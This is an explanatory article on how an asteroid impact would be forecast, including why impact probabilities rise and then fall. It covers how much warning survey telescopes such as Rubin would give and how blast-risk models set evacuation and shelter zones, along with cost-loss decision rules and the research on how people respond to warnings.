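# Evacuating before a forecast asteroid impact: why a long warning does not guarantee action

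## How an impact would be forecast, and what would stay uncertain

Asteroids, which are bodies of rock or metal that orbit the Sun, occasionally hit the Earth. Astronomers who find one beforehand can work out when and where it will arrive. The best forecast so far was accurate to within seconds and 400 metres, whereas a hurricane forecast made a day ahead usually misses by tens of kilometres. Past responses to other hazards give reason to doubt that officials would tell people to leave the forecast area, or that people would leave in time.

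Harmful impacts are rare. *An Early Warning System for Asteroid Impact* (Tonry, 2010) estimates that a 10-metre asteroid hits about once a decade, a 50-metre one about once in 1,000 years and a 140-metre one once in 20,000 years or more, with each figure uncertain by at least a factor of two. In 1908 an object exploded over Tunguska, in Siberia, and flattened about 1,000 square kilometres of trees. In February 2013 an object about 17 metres across exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of about 500 kilotons of TNT. It injured about 1,500 people, and nobody had detected it beforehand (Vereš, Farnocchia and colleagues, 2014, *The effect of parallax and cadence on asteroid impact probabilities*).

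By mid-2026 astronomers had found 11 asteroids before they struck, with 2 to 20 hours' notice, according to *Simulated LSST Observations of Real Metre-scale Imminent Impactors* (Frazer, Devillepoix and Deam, 2026). All were a few metres across at most, and nobody had to leave home. Because there is no asteroid evacuation on record, evidence about how people would respond has to come from hurricanes, tornadoes, volcanoes and earthquakes. How well that evidence applies to an asteroid impact depends on what the forecast would look like as it developed.

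### How observations become a probability

A telescope image shows an asteroid's position in the sky but does not directly show its distance. Images from several nights let astronomers fit an orbit, and the fit improves as the observations become more precise and span more time. *Global Asteroid Risk Analysis* (Rumpf, 2014) explains that the fit determines the orbit's shape much more precisely than the asteroid's position along it. When astronomers project the orbit years ahead, the possible positions therefore form a long, thin line. If the Earth is on that line, some of the possible orbits end in a collision.

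The impact probability is the chance, given current observations, that the asteroid hits the Earth on a stated date. Roughly, it equals the share of the line that the Earth covers:

$$P \approx \frac{\text{width of the Earth}}{\text{length of the line}}$$

The Earth is 12,756 km wide, so it covers about 1.3% of a 1,000,000 km line of possible asteroid positions and about 4% of a 300,000 km line. Once the line is much shorter than the Earth's width, the estimated chance of impact goes to zero or towards 100%.

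Working systems refine this in two ways. Positions near the middle of the line are likelier than those at its ends, so the software weights them, and the Earth's gravity pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise pass close by, so the target is a little wider than the planet. The European Space Agency (ESA) runs a monitor for imminent impacts, which *The ESA Meerkat Asteroid Guard* (2026) describes. It tries a grid of possible orbits, runs each forward 30 days, and computes

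$$P = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,\kappa_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the probability of orbit $i$ given the observations, and $\kappa_i$ is 1 if that orbit hits the Earth and 0 if it misses.

### Why a rising figure usually ends in an all-clear

Suppose there are 1,000 asteroids, and each is equally likely to be anywhere on its own line of possible positions, which is 1,000,000 km long and crosses the Earth. New observations shorten every line to 300,000 km around the asteroid's true position. About 700 of the lines no longer reach the Earth, so those asteroids will miss. The other 300 still cross it, and because the Earth now covers a larger share of each line, the probability of impact for those asteroids triples.

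| Length of the line | Impact probability while the Earth is still on it | Asteroids still in question, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 1.3% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 km | 4.3% | about 300 |
| 50,000 km | 26% | about 50 |
| much less than the Earth's width | near 100% | about 13 |

Thirteen asteroids are on a collision course from the start, and the estimated probability of impact for each rises past 4% and then 26%. The same happens for many asteroids that miss. At 4% the odds are still about 22 to 1 against an impact, and at 26% about 3 to 1 against. A rising probability is a reason to worry more, but not a reason to expect further rises, because the latest figure already includes the information in the earlier ones.

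ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* calls this rise and sudden fall a well understood pattern. The impact probability for Apophis, which is about 375 metres across, reached almost 3% at the end of 2004. Within days, astronomers ruled the impact out using archive images from three months before its discovery, as Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) recall in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 2,221 objects with some chance of impact, usually tiny, compared with 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids. Asteroid 2026 WM3 joined the list in late November, and its impact probability was already falling by the end of the month.

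The probabilities in these cases were sound, but people who learned of every case would have heard a series of false alarms, in the sense that no impact followed.

An impact probability can also go unrefined for years. After an asteroid passes the Earth, it fades as it recedes until no telescope can follow it, and observers must wait for its next return. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, simulated how that asteroid's impact probability might change before it faded from view. It would most likely fall below 0.1%, but at worst it would rise above 20%. Governments would then have had to wait years for observations that could refine the estimate.

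### From a corridor to a point

Each point on the line represents an asteroid that arrives slightly earlier or later. The Earth moves its own width along its orbit in about seven minutes, so a difference of minutes can separate a hit from a miss, and smaller differences change where on the rotating Earth the asteroid lands. The risk corridor is the band across the globe where the asteroid would strike if it hit. Rumpf computes it by starting from one orbit that hits, shifting the asteroid's timing by 100 seconds at a time, and recording each point of impact. Near the ends of the corridor, the steps shrink to a tenth of a second, until the asteroid only grazes the Earth's leading or trailing edge.

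The resulting corridor is very long and often very narrow. For 2011 AG5, a 140-metre asteroid for which later observations ruled out an impact, the corridor ran over South America from one edge of the Earth to the other, but the standard deviation across its width was only about 7 km. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), gives a corridor that begins in the eastern Pacific and crosses northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa.

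At this stage, the danger to any one town is far smaller than the overall impact probability. If that probability is 1.3%, spread evenly along a 15,000 km corridor, the chance of an impact within 25 km of a given town, measured along the corridor, is about 1 in 23,000. That is too low for a mayor to order an evacuation, so the corridor is mainly useful for identifying which countries should be coordinating with each other.

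Once the whole line of possible positions lies within the Earth, the impact is certain and the corridor shortens with every new observation. Radar shortens it much faster because it measures an asteroid's distance to within a few metres. In March 2021, radar observations of Apophis cut the uncertainty in its predicted position for 2029 from hundreds of kilometres to a few, according to ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026). So the impact location can be known eight years ahead if the asteroid passes close enough to Earth and a suitable radar is working.

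Without radar, a precise forecast may come only in the last hours. Astronomers discovered 2023 CX1 less than seven hours before it broke up over Normandy, and predicted the place to within 400 metres and the time to within a few seconds, as Egal, Vida and colleagues (2025) report in *Catastrophic disruption of asteroid 2023 CX1 and implications for planetary defense*. It was 72 cm across and very near when they found it. Vereš and colleagues calculate that if a single low-precision survey found an asteroid more than 100 metres across while it was far away, astronomers could need many days or weeks just to establish that it would hit.

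### Why the size stays uncertain for longer

Blast damage depends on energy, and energy on speed and mass. The orbit gives the speed, but an ordinary telescope measures only reflected sunlight, and a small pale asteroid can look exactly like a large dark one. The usual conversion is

$$D = \frac{1329}{\sqrt{p}}\,10^{-H/5}$$

where $D$ is the diameter in kilometres, $H$ the brightness the asteroid would have at a standard distance (a lower number is brighter), and $p$ the fraction of light it reflects. Using this formula with $p$ between 0.15 and 0.40, *The discovery and characterization of Earth-crossing asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) arrives at 30 to 65 metres. That sounds like a factor of two. Volume goes with the cube of the diameter, though, so the energy could differ tenfold even if the density were known.

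Two equally bright asteroids can differ greatly in size and impact energy. Tonry gives typical values for the two most common types. A stony asteroid reflects about 20% of the light that hits it and has a density of 2 to 3 grams per cubic centimetre, while a dark, carbon-rich one reflects about 5% and has a density of about 1.5. At the same brightness, $H = 22$, and an arrival speed of 15 km a second, the stony asteroid would be about 118 metres across and release about 58 megatons of energy, while the dark one would be about 237 metres across and release about 280 megatons. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of energy, so the dark asteroid would threaten an area nearly three times as large.

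The forecast for 2023 CX1 used the asteroid's brightness to estimate a radius of 40 to 85 cm, but recordings of the fireball and laboratory work on the recovered meteorites later gave about 36 cm.

The damage also depends on how the asteroid breaks up. Most small stony asteroids crumble in stages, but 2023 CX1 held together until about 28 km up and then released 98% of its energy almost at once. Egal and colleagues simulated both kinds of break-up for an explosion the size of Tunguska. Overpressure, the rise in air pressure in the blast wave, exceeded about 1.3 pounds per square inch over an area four times as large when the break-up was sudden. They advise planners to consider evacuating the ground beneath the expected burst if an incoming asteroid appears likely to break up this way. Identifying such an asteroid would require measuring its spectrum in time, which nobody managed for 2023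 CX1. The advice also relies on a body tens of metres across behaving like one less than a metre across.

Better measurements are possible for some asteroids. Infrared telescopes record the heat an asteroid gives off, which narrows the estimate of its size, and radar shows size, shape and rotation directly. But few dishes can transmit a strong enough radar signal. The Arecibo dish failed in 2020, and in November 2026 the 70-metre dish at Goldstone, in California, was under maintenance. A spacecraft visit gives the best measurements, because the asteroid's pull on the spacecraft reveals the asteroid's mass, but such a mission needs years of notice.

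### How much warning to expect

Farnocchia, Bernardi and Valsecchi (2011), in *Efficiency of a wide-area survey in achieving short- and long-term warning*, simulated a century of nightly searches of the whole visible sky. Of impactors around 160 metres in size, 87% were detected on an earlier pass and 4% arrived unseen. At around 10 metres, the shares were 17% and 52%. The rest were detected only on their final approach. Warnings therefore tend to be either days to weeks long or years long.

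The newest estimates are for the ten-year sky survey by the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. In *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors*, Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues (2026) simulated 17,424 impactors by shifting the timing of model asteroids so that they hit the Earth. They counted an impactor as discovered if Rubin detected it twice a night on three nights within 15 days.

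| Diameter | Discovered | Discovered with a stated warning time | Median warning | Found more than a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 10.5% | 5.5% | 12 days | 0.4% |
| 20–50 m | 26.8% | 14.0% | 22 days | 2.1% |
| 50–140 m | 50.3% | 32.7% | 106 days | 10.1% |
| over 140 m | 79.7% | 64.4% | 3.3 years | 39.0% |

The percentages are shares of all simulated impactors of that size, but the medians cover only those that Rubin found, so "a median of 22 days" describes a minority of them. The third column, which adds up the paper's breakdown by warning time, is well below the second. The second column probably includes asteroids that Rubin identified only after the impact date, since the simulated bodies continue past the Earth. The third column is more relevant to evacuation.

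The last row is based on only 59 asteroids. For the same size class, Kiker and colleagues found 70.4%, compared with Cheng and colleagues' 79.7%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the other study's inclusion of impacts after the survey ends.

Metre-sized objects would still arrive with little warning. *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST* (2026) gives a median warning time of about 1.6 days for those that Rubin finds, longer than the record so far of about 21 hours. Tonry designed ATLAS, a network of small telescopes that now scans the sky for objects close to impact, to give a week's warning of a 50-metre object and three weeks' warning of a 140-metre one. However, ground-based telescopes cannot see objects that come from the direction of the Sun, which Vereš and colleagues estimate make up about 40% of impactors.

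### When only people can move

With enough time, a space agency could push the asteroid off course. NASA's DART spacecraft showed in 2022 that a collision can change an asteroid's orbit. Rumpf treats evacuation as the likely response to asteroids of up to a few tens of metres, or to any that give less than three years' warning. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search of old images for that asteroid, considers even one four-year orbit too little time to prepare a redirect mission. In the Rubin simulation, only about a third of the impactors over 140 metres came with at least 3.3 years' warning. For most impacts, then, the remaining options are evacuation and shelter.

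Evacuating and sheltering are both protective actions, meaning things people do to reduce harm. Evacuating gets people away from the blast but takes hours or days and requires roads, fuel and somewhere to go. Sheltering in a basement or an inner room away from windows takes minutes. It can be enough where the blast would break glass, but not where it would bring down the building. The boundary between these two zones depends on the impact energy, which is the quantity astronomers would know least well.

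Lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of the hazard. It is shorter than the warning times in the table, which start at discovery, before anyone has confirmed an impact or told the public. Clearance time is the time needed to empty an area after officials order an evacuation. If a town has 72 hours of lead time and needs 48 to clear, an order that comes after 30 hours is too late for some residents.

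American weather forecasters issue a watch when a hazard is possible and people should prepare, and a warning when it is imminent or under way and people should act. An evacuation order is a government instruction to leave a stated area. Officials often call it mandatory but seldom enforce it. IAWN addressed its notice about 2024 YR4 to a United Nations office and a committee of space agencies. If an impact were forecast, someone else would have to turn such a notice into an instruction to a town, and residents would then have to decide whether to follow it.

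## Who should leave, and when: what calculation says

An evacuation order has to name an area and a time. To set the area for two hypothetical impacts, Robertson, Wheeler and Mathias of NASA's Ames Research Center calculated the blast pressure at each distance and converted it into a death rate (*Evacuation and Shelter Plans for Asteroid Impacts*, 2023). They drew the evacuation boundary where the death rate for people in good shelter fell to one in a million. Most of the relevant work on timing concerns hurricanes and volcanoes.

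### From blast pressure to a death rate

In most impacts on land, the blast wave does the most damage. Robertson and colleagues calculate its pressure with a formula for explosions in open air, then double the result because the ground reflects the wave. In the formula, the distance at which the wave has a given pressure scales with the cube root of the explosion's energy.

Evidence about blast deaths comes from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the American nuclear tests of the 1950s, in which engineers exposed houses and basement shelters to real blasts. A pressure of 1.7 psi blew in the doors and windows of a wooden house but left it standing. At 5 psi a wooden house was levelled, although someone in the basement would have had a reasonable chance of surviving. These records stop at about 1 psi, where fewer than 1 in 100 people die. To estimate deaths at lower pressures, the researchers calculated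 the wind speed behind a weak blast wave and used death rates from hurricanes with similar winds. This method can be checked against Chelyabinsk, where about 0.5 psi hit a city of 1.1 million people. The injuries, none of them fatal, roughly match the toll expected from a tropical storm.

The researchers then fitted two curves of the form

$$F = e^{-a/P^{k}}$$

where $F$ is the share of people killed, $P$ is the overpressure in psi, and $k$ is about 1.26. The constant $a$ is 6.49 for people caught by surprise and 33.12 for people who take shelter. Shelter here means the basement of a reinforced concrete building, a storm shelter, or a strengthened corner that a household has built in its own basement. The curves give these death rates:

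| Overpressure | Typical damage | Caught by surprise | In shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 psi | minor damage to most houses | about 1 in 700 | negligible |
| 2 psi | structural damage to wooden houses | about 7% | about 1 in a million |
| 4 psi | most houses destroyed | about 32% | about 0.3% |
| 10 psi | even reinforced concrete destroyed | about 70% | about 16% |

At 2 psi, shelter cuts the risk by a factor of tens of thousands, but at 10 psi it cuts the risk by a factor of only about four. Robertson and colleagues call the pressure limits preliminary because the curves are based on little data.

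The limit of one in a million also comes from hurricanes. In a statistical model of past American storms, about 30% of people leave before a category 1 hurricane and nearly everyone leaves before a category 5. With those evacuation rates, about one person per million of the original population dies, whatever the strength of the storm. Robertson and colleagues treat this as the risk that Americans accept. That reading is open to doubt because the rate also reflects building codes, forecasts and roads. It is also an average over everyone who lived in the area, including those who left, but the researchers apply it to a person who has stayed and is sheltering in a basement.

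### The two impacts

The smaller asteroid is 105 metres across and hits a forest near the border of Germany, Austria and Czechia. The larger one is 800 metres across and hits Nigeria, about 330 km from Lagos. Both come from exercises at planetary defence conferences.

| | 105 m, central Europe | 800 m, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | about 35 megatons | about 10,300 megatons |
| Everyone should leave | within 55 km (0.8 million people) | within 130 km (7 million) |
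| Everyone should leave or take proper shelter | out to 190 km (about 15 million people in all) | out to 470 km (about 150 million) |
| Expected deaths with no warning | 100,000 | 1.9 million |
| Expected deaths with time only to shelter | 7,000 | 160,000 |
| Expected deaths with time to evacuate | 17 | 145 |

Beyond the shelter zone, people need only keep away from windows. In the European case, windows would break as far out as about 450 km, an area with 100 million people.

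These are averages over many possible blasts. In the European case, radar had measured the diameter to within 11 metres a week before impact, but the density was still uncertain, and the energy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 100 megatons. For a blast so severe that its probability is one in a million, the evacuation radius grows to 72 km, an area with 1.8 million people. The shelter radius increases to 270 km, and deaths rise to 900 even with an evacuation. Officials would have to decide how severe a blast to plan for, between the average and this extreme.

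Knowing the asteroid's mass would let planners draw a tighter evacuation boundary. In the Nigerian case, a spacecraft had already visited the asteroid and measured its energy to within 1%, so the boundary is where the expected pressure is 2 psi. In the European case, it is at 1.3 psi because the asteroid might be unusually heavy, which raises the risk for everyone farther out.

### If some people stay

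The estimate of 17 deaths follows almost directly from the chosen risk limit. Robertson and colleagues assume that nearly everyone within 190 km leaves or shelters well enough to face a one-in-a-million risk of death. Among 15 million people, that gives about 15 deaths, and they expect two more farther out, probably in Vienna. They acknowledge that a real evacuation may go less well, because the rare spectacle could attract thrill-seekers.

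A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose some share of the population does not follow the advice, and these people are spread across the area like everyone else. If they do nothing, the upper limit on deaths among them is their share of the 100,000 expected without warning, because people who have heard the warning would probably at least be indoors. If they shelter where they are, the expected deaths among them are their share of the 7,000.

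| Share who do not follow the advice | Extra deaths if they do nothing | Extra deaths if they shelter at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | up to 1,000 | 70 |
| 5% | up to 5,000 | 350 |
| 20% | up to 20,000 | 1,400 |

If just one person in 6,000 did nothing, the death toll of 17 would double, and far more than 5% of people usually stay before hurricanes. If the people who refuse to leave sheltered in a good basement, about 93% of the extra deaths would be prevented, so an evacuation order should also include instructions for them.

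### When leaving is worth the cost

The zones above apply once the impact is certain. Before then, officials need a rule for acting on a probability. The cost-loss rule is to act when the probability of the event times the loss avoided exceeds the cost of acting:

$$P > \frac{C}{L}$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the evacuation and $L$ is the loss that it would prevent. In the central European case, if moving one person costs \$2,000, moving 800,000 people costs \$1.6 billion. If the asteroid hits and people have only sheltered, 7,000 die, a loss of \$70 billion if each life is valued at \$10 million. $C/L$ is then 2.3%, so evacuation is worth its cost once the chance of an impact at that place exceeds 2.3%.

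All three inputs are debatable. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a life at \$14.2 million, which lowers the threshold to about 1.6%. If residents had no shelter, the loss would be 100,000 lives and the threshold would fall to about 0.16%. The \$2,000 cost per person is the weakest input. Gellman et al. (2024), who used mobile-phone movement records to estimate what hurricane evacuations cost people, note that there is little evidence on these costs. An evacuation lasting months could cost several times as much per person.

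Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, apply the same rule to Vesuvius, the volcano beside Naples. They write the threshold per person:

$$\frac{C}{L} = \frac{R}{V E}$$

where $R$ is the cost of moving one person, $V$ is the value of a life, and $E$ is the share of residents who would owe their lives to the evacuation. The number of residents cancels out, so a large city does not need a higher probability than a village unless it costs more per head to empty. With €8,000 for three months away, €800,000 per life and 10% of residents saved, they get a threshold of 10%. Wild, Bebbington and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, calculated thresholds for the volcanic field under Auckland. They ranged from about 0.3% to 2%, depending on the length of the evacuation and the value of a life.

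All of these are far below the confidence that most scientists want before they speak publicly. Marzocchi and Woo give the example of a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow, a fast-moving avalanche of hot gas and rock. A volcanologist may think that chance too low to justify an evacuation, while someone living in the flow's path may find it intolerable.

The cost-loss rule and the one-in-a-million limit give different boundaries. A person in a good basement 55 km from the European impact has a one-in-a-million chance of dying. At \$10 million per life, removing that risk is worth \$10, but leaving costs \$2,000. On these assumptions, leaving is worth the cost only where the chance of death exceeds 1 in 5,000, even if the impact is certain. If the energy is known, the fitted curves put that threshold at about 3 psi for someone in proper shelter and about 0.8 psi for someone with none. Households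 without basements should therefore evacuate from a much wider area than households with them. A single circle on a map is much easier to announce but does not show this difference.

### The value of waiting

The rule has another weakness, which matters most while the impact point is uncertain. Suppose an impact is certain but the risk corridor is still 4,800 km long. The evacuation zone is 110 km across, so a town on the corridor has a 2.3% chance of being inside it. Every town on the corridor then meets the threshold, and officials following the rule would evacuate a strip across a continent, even if a few more nights of observations would show that most of it was safe.

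Wild and colleagues met the same problem in Auckland, where nobody knows in advance which part of the volcanic field will erupt. In an earlier version of their calculation, a 31% chance of an eruption was enough to put the whole field in the evacuation zone, wherever the warning signs were. The remedy is partly better information about where an eruption would occur and partly recognising that officials can revise their decision the next day.

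Eva Regnier, a decision scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and the meteorologist Patrick Harr built this into the rule for hurricanes. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, they replace the choice between protecting and not protecting with a choice between protecting and waiting, which officials face again every six hours. The rule becomes

$$C < pL - W$$

where $p$ is the probability of a strike and $W$ is the value of waiting, meaning what officials can expect to save by deciding after the next forecast.

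Officials often have to order hurricane evacuations before they know where the storm will strike, so many prove unnecessary. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) modelled storm movement from historic tracks and compared the uncertainty in a storm's path with typical clearance times. Officials who accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a storm that does strike must accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms. In some places the figure is over 90%. Deciding 48 hours ahead instead of 72 would save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year around major population centres. Kim and Bickel (2008) point out in *Roads or Radar* that this estimate assumes each evacuation covers 460 miles of coast.

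How much the next forecast will help depends on the place. In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr imagine two officials who each face a category 3 hurricane 36 hours away with a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds. In Miami the forecast will not improve much for at least 12 hours, so it may be right to order the evacuation immediately. In Norfolk, Virginia, it will improve sharply within 6 to 12 hours, so it may be right to wait. For hurricanes, the gain from planning around expected forecast improvements is modest. In *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (2006), Regnier and Harr found savings of up to 8% in examples for Norfolk and Galveston, compared with making a new one-off decision at each forecast.

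Marzocchi and Woo's version of the rule is easier to apply to an asteroid. Evacuate now if

$$\Delta U > O \times \frac{C}{L}$$

where $\Delta U$ is the extra share of residents whom a delay would leave behind, and $O$ is the odds that the threat will fall rather than rise by the next bulletin. Suppose that a town has a 10% chance of being in the zone and that tomorrow's observations will settle the question. The odds are 9 to 1 that the town is safe. With the 2.3% threshold from above, leaving tonight makes sense only if a day's delay would strand more than about 21% of residents.

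Three weeks before impact, a day's delay strands nobody, so the officials should wait. Two days before impact, in a town that takes 48 hours to clear, a day's delay could strand half the population, so they should order people out at once. If the chance of impact were 50%, they should not delay if that would strand more than 2.3% of the population.

Waiting to evacuate is more attractive for an asteroid than for a hurricane, for two reasons. An asteroid does not stall or turn, so new observations reliably narrow the impact area, and astronomers can estimate in advance how much the next set will help. The arrival time is also known. A hurricane may speed up or slow down, so American emergency managers use software that calculates an earliest and a latest time to start an evacuation. For an asteroid, the latest start is the impact time minus the time needed to clear the area, with some margin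 for error.

But waiting for a better estimate of the size may not help. In the European case, the energy remained uncertain by a factor of several in the last week, even after radar had measured the diameter. Unless a radar or spacecraft measurement is expected, officials should set the evacuation radius early, assuming a heavy asteroid, and wait only for the impact location.

### What cannot wait

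Delay does little harm only while the town could still empty in time after an order, and that depends on earlier preparation. If officials hold back the order and also fail to book buses, the town will take longer to clear, so the deadline for deciding comes sooner. Some officials facing hurricanes and eruptions have missed that deadline. Faster evacuation lets officials wait for a better forecast. Kim and Bickel treat spending on roads and spending on forecasting as substitutes.

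Preparations cost much less than an evacuation, so the cost-loss rule justifies them at much lower probabilities. Suppose that \$10 million spent on buses and traffic plans would get an extra 10% of the European inner zone out in time. If the asteroid hit there, that would save about 700 people who would otherwise have died in shelters, a benefit of \$7 billion on the earlier assumptions. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of an impact there is above about 0.14%.

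Louisiana's hurricane plan, which Robertson and colleagues suggest as a model, follows this logic. When a storm threatens the coast, the state calls up the National Guard, clears evacuation routes and arranges help with neighbouring states. Two to three days before landfall it tells residents to get ready. In the last two days at the latest, it orders evacuations and helps hospitals, nursing homes and prisons.

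For an asteroid, the early work would also include finding out who has a usable basement, because shelters take time to build and people without one have to evacuate even if they live farther from the impact site. Officials need to choose the probability at which they will act. Wild and colleagues write that agreeing on a threshold before a crisis takes pressure off scientists and officials, and Marzocchi and Woo add that a set procedure leaves a record for any later inquiry into a false alarm.

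The international thresholds allow less time for this. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), from a group of space agencies that plans missions against asteroids, calls for IAWN to issue a warning once the impact probability exceeds 1% for an object over 10 metres across. It recommends planning on the ground only above 10%, for objects over 20 metres that could hit within 20 years. It gives the reason that planners can determine the risk corridor at that level, but IAWN published a corridor for 2024 YR4, whose impact probability never came near 10%. With decades of warning, a 10% trigger does little harm. With three weeks' warning, the probability could go from 1% to near certainty in days, and planners would lose time they could have gained at little expense by starting earlier.

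### What the sums leave out

The blast model is least reliable for the largest impacts. It assumes that the wave spreads evenly in all directions, but beyond a few hundred kilometres the atmosphere can channel it, so it weakens more slowly. The model also leaves out the effects of heat and fire on people in basements. For the 800-metre asteroid, heat did more damage than the blast in 17% of simulated cases at the 2 psi level, and a basement under a burning house is not a safe shelter. Robertson and colleagues cite the 1980 eruption of Mount St Helens, which was far more powerful than expected and killed 57 people, only three of them inside the evacuation zones. Officials had planned to enlarge the zones but had not done so.

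Evacuating also kills people, and the figure of 17 deaths does not include them. The evacuation of Houston for Hurricane Rita in 2005 killed more people than the storm would have been expected to. Taylor (2007), in *Eastern North Carolina Marine Corps Forces and Installations High Intensity Hurricane Evacuation*, calculated that moving personnel off the bases was about as dangerous as riding out a hurricane there. The bases have strong shelters and lie some way inland, so the result does not apply to people near an impact, but it is relevant to the outer zone, where the risk in a basement is tiny.

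The list of costs is incomplete too. Wild and colleagues include stress, accommodation, transport and the effects of closed businesses on the wider economy. PreventionWeb's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* describes a newer model that adds the long-term cost of losing public trust. With years of warning, house prices in the named area would probably fall as soon as the map was published. Residents would bear that loss whether or not anyone ordered them to leave, and even if the asteroid missed, so it is a cost of publishing the map rather than of evacuating.

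Evacuees also need somewhere to stay. Staying with relatives costs little, but there may not be enough hotel rooms nearby for 800,000 people. In the Nigerian case, the shelter zone also covers all of Benin and most of Togo, so many people might cross a border. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (Simó-Soler and Peña-Asensio, 2021) proposes a new status of "impact refugee" because the 1951 Refugee Convention has a closed list of grounds for refugee status, and people fleeing a forecast impact would not fit any of them.

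Clearance time depends on how many people leave. In the European case, 0.8 million people must leave, but about 14 million more may choose between leaving and sheltering. If 5% of them drive away, they add roughly 700,000 people and nearly double the traffic out of the region. A clearance time calculated for the inner zone alone would then be far too short.

The slowest residents would need longer still. Marzocchi and Woo write that evacuations have a long tail of people who leave late or never. Some are ill or disabled, some fear looting, and some distrust the scientists. More than 5,000 of the Marines in Taylor's study were students without their own transport. Marzocchi and Woo recommend moving frail people first, at a lower probability than everyone else, because they are more likely to die if they stay and more likely to be stranded by a delay. For the rest, the clearance time depends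 heavily on how soon after the order each household decides to go, which a traffic model has to assume.

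## How people turn a warning into action

Anyone modelling evacuation traffic has to assume how many households will leave after an order and when each will set off. Sociologists have studied both questions since the 1950s, in floods, hurricanes, eruptions and chemical accidents. Two accounts bring much of this work together. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen describe a sequence of steps between hearing a warning and acting on it. Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry add people's beliefs about the danger, the possible actions and the officials giving the advice.

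### Losses at each step

Mileti and Sorensen reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990). In their account, people have to hear a warning, understand it, believe it, decide that it applies to them, and confirm it with other sources before they act.

People can drop out at any step. Some never hear the warning, perhaps because they are asleep or away from home. In an earlier review, *Warning and evacuation*, Sorensen and Mileti (1988) concluded that officials can usually warn a population in three to four hours, and that with less than one hour some people get no warning. About half of the public heard informally rather than from an official source. People who do hear a warning may interpret it differently. A flood warning can make one person picture a wall of water and another ankle-deep runoff, and some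 people take a 50% probability as near certainty while others take it as unlikely. Others believe the warning but think the danger will fall on someone else. Even a family that has decided to leave may stay to look for a missing pet.

To see how the losses compound, suppose that 90% of the people who reach each step get past it. After six steps the share who act is

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

| Share who pass each step | Share who act |
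|---|---|
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

If 90% of people complete each step, a siren network that reached everybody would raise the share who complete every step only from 53% to 59%. Raising the rate at each step to 95% would increase that share much more.

Repeating the warning also helps. The first warning led 53% of people to act. If each later warning led the same share of the remaining people to act, 78% would have acted after two warnings and 90% after three. These figures are too optimistic, because people who ignored the first warning are probably more likely than average to ignore the next.

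Real decisions are less orderly than this arithmetic. Mileti and Sorensen describe a teenager who evacuates to skip school and an older woman who goes because her daughter insists, neither of whom needs to believe the warning. People also seek confirmation throughout the process, and each new piece of information can send them back to the beginning. Most of the studies in the review looked for simple correlations in a single event. Mileti and Sorensen knew of no study that had measured every part of their model together, and they call the model a hypothesis that still needs testing.

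A forecast asteroid would be hard to believe in because the sky would look normal until shortly before impact. Heavy rain makes a flood warning easier to believe, and Mileti and Sorensen note how difficult it is to issue one on a sunny day. Radiation leaks are also invisible, and Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, apply much the same account of how people respond to warnings to nuclear accidents. Officials can partly make up for the lack of visible signs by explaining why there are none.

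### Beliefs about the danger, the action and the source

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on the same kind of field studies. In the model, people use warnings, sights and sounds, and what others are doing to form beliefs about the threat, the protective actions open to them, and the people and organisations involved, such as officials, scientists, journalists and neighbours. It matters whether people think this last group is expert, trustworthy and responsible for protecting the public.

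People then face a series of questions. The right-hand column below applies these questions to an asteroid.

| Question | Why it might be hard to answer before an impact |
|---|---|
| Is there a real threat? | Nothing is visible, and earlier scares ended in an all-clear |
| Do I need to protect myself? | The risk corridor may be thousands of kilometres long |
| What can I do? | Few people have ever thought about it |
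| What is the best thing to do? | It depends on distance, energy and whether the home has a good basement |
| Do I need to do it now? | The arrival time is known, so an early start has no obvious benefit |

People who cannot answer one of the questions look for more information before going on. Lindell and Perry warn that an ambiguous message can keep people searching until it is too late to act. People sometimes skip this process and leave without being told why if the warning comes from a very credible or powerful source.

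People who decide to leave may still be unable to. Some households have no car, or one partner has taken it to work. Some people are too ill to travel, and some have nowhere to go. Families rarely evacuate while their members are apart, unless they can get in touch and agree on a place to meet. Language can also keep people from receiving a warning at all. In Saragosa, Texas, residents who listened to Spanish-language stations missed the tornado warnings broadcast on English-language radio.

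Beliefs about a protective action can matter more than fear of the hazard. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* tested the model with telephone surveys of 400 residents of a petrochemical town in each of four years between 1995 and 2012. People's opinions of sheltering indoors, and their sense of what those around them expected, predicted whether they intended to shelter, but how threatening they found the hazard did not. If this holds for an impact, describing the destruction more vividly would persuade fewer people than telling them which bus and route to take and where they would sleep. But sheltering at home takes almost no money or effort, and the surveys measured only what people said they would do.

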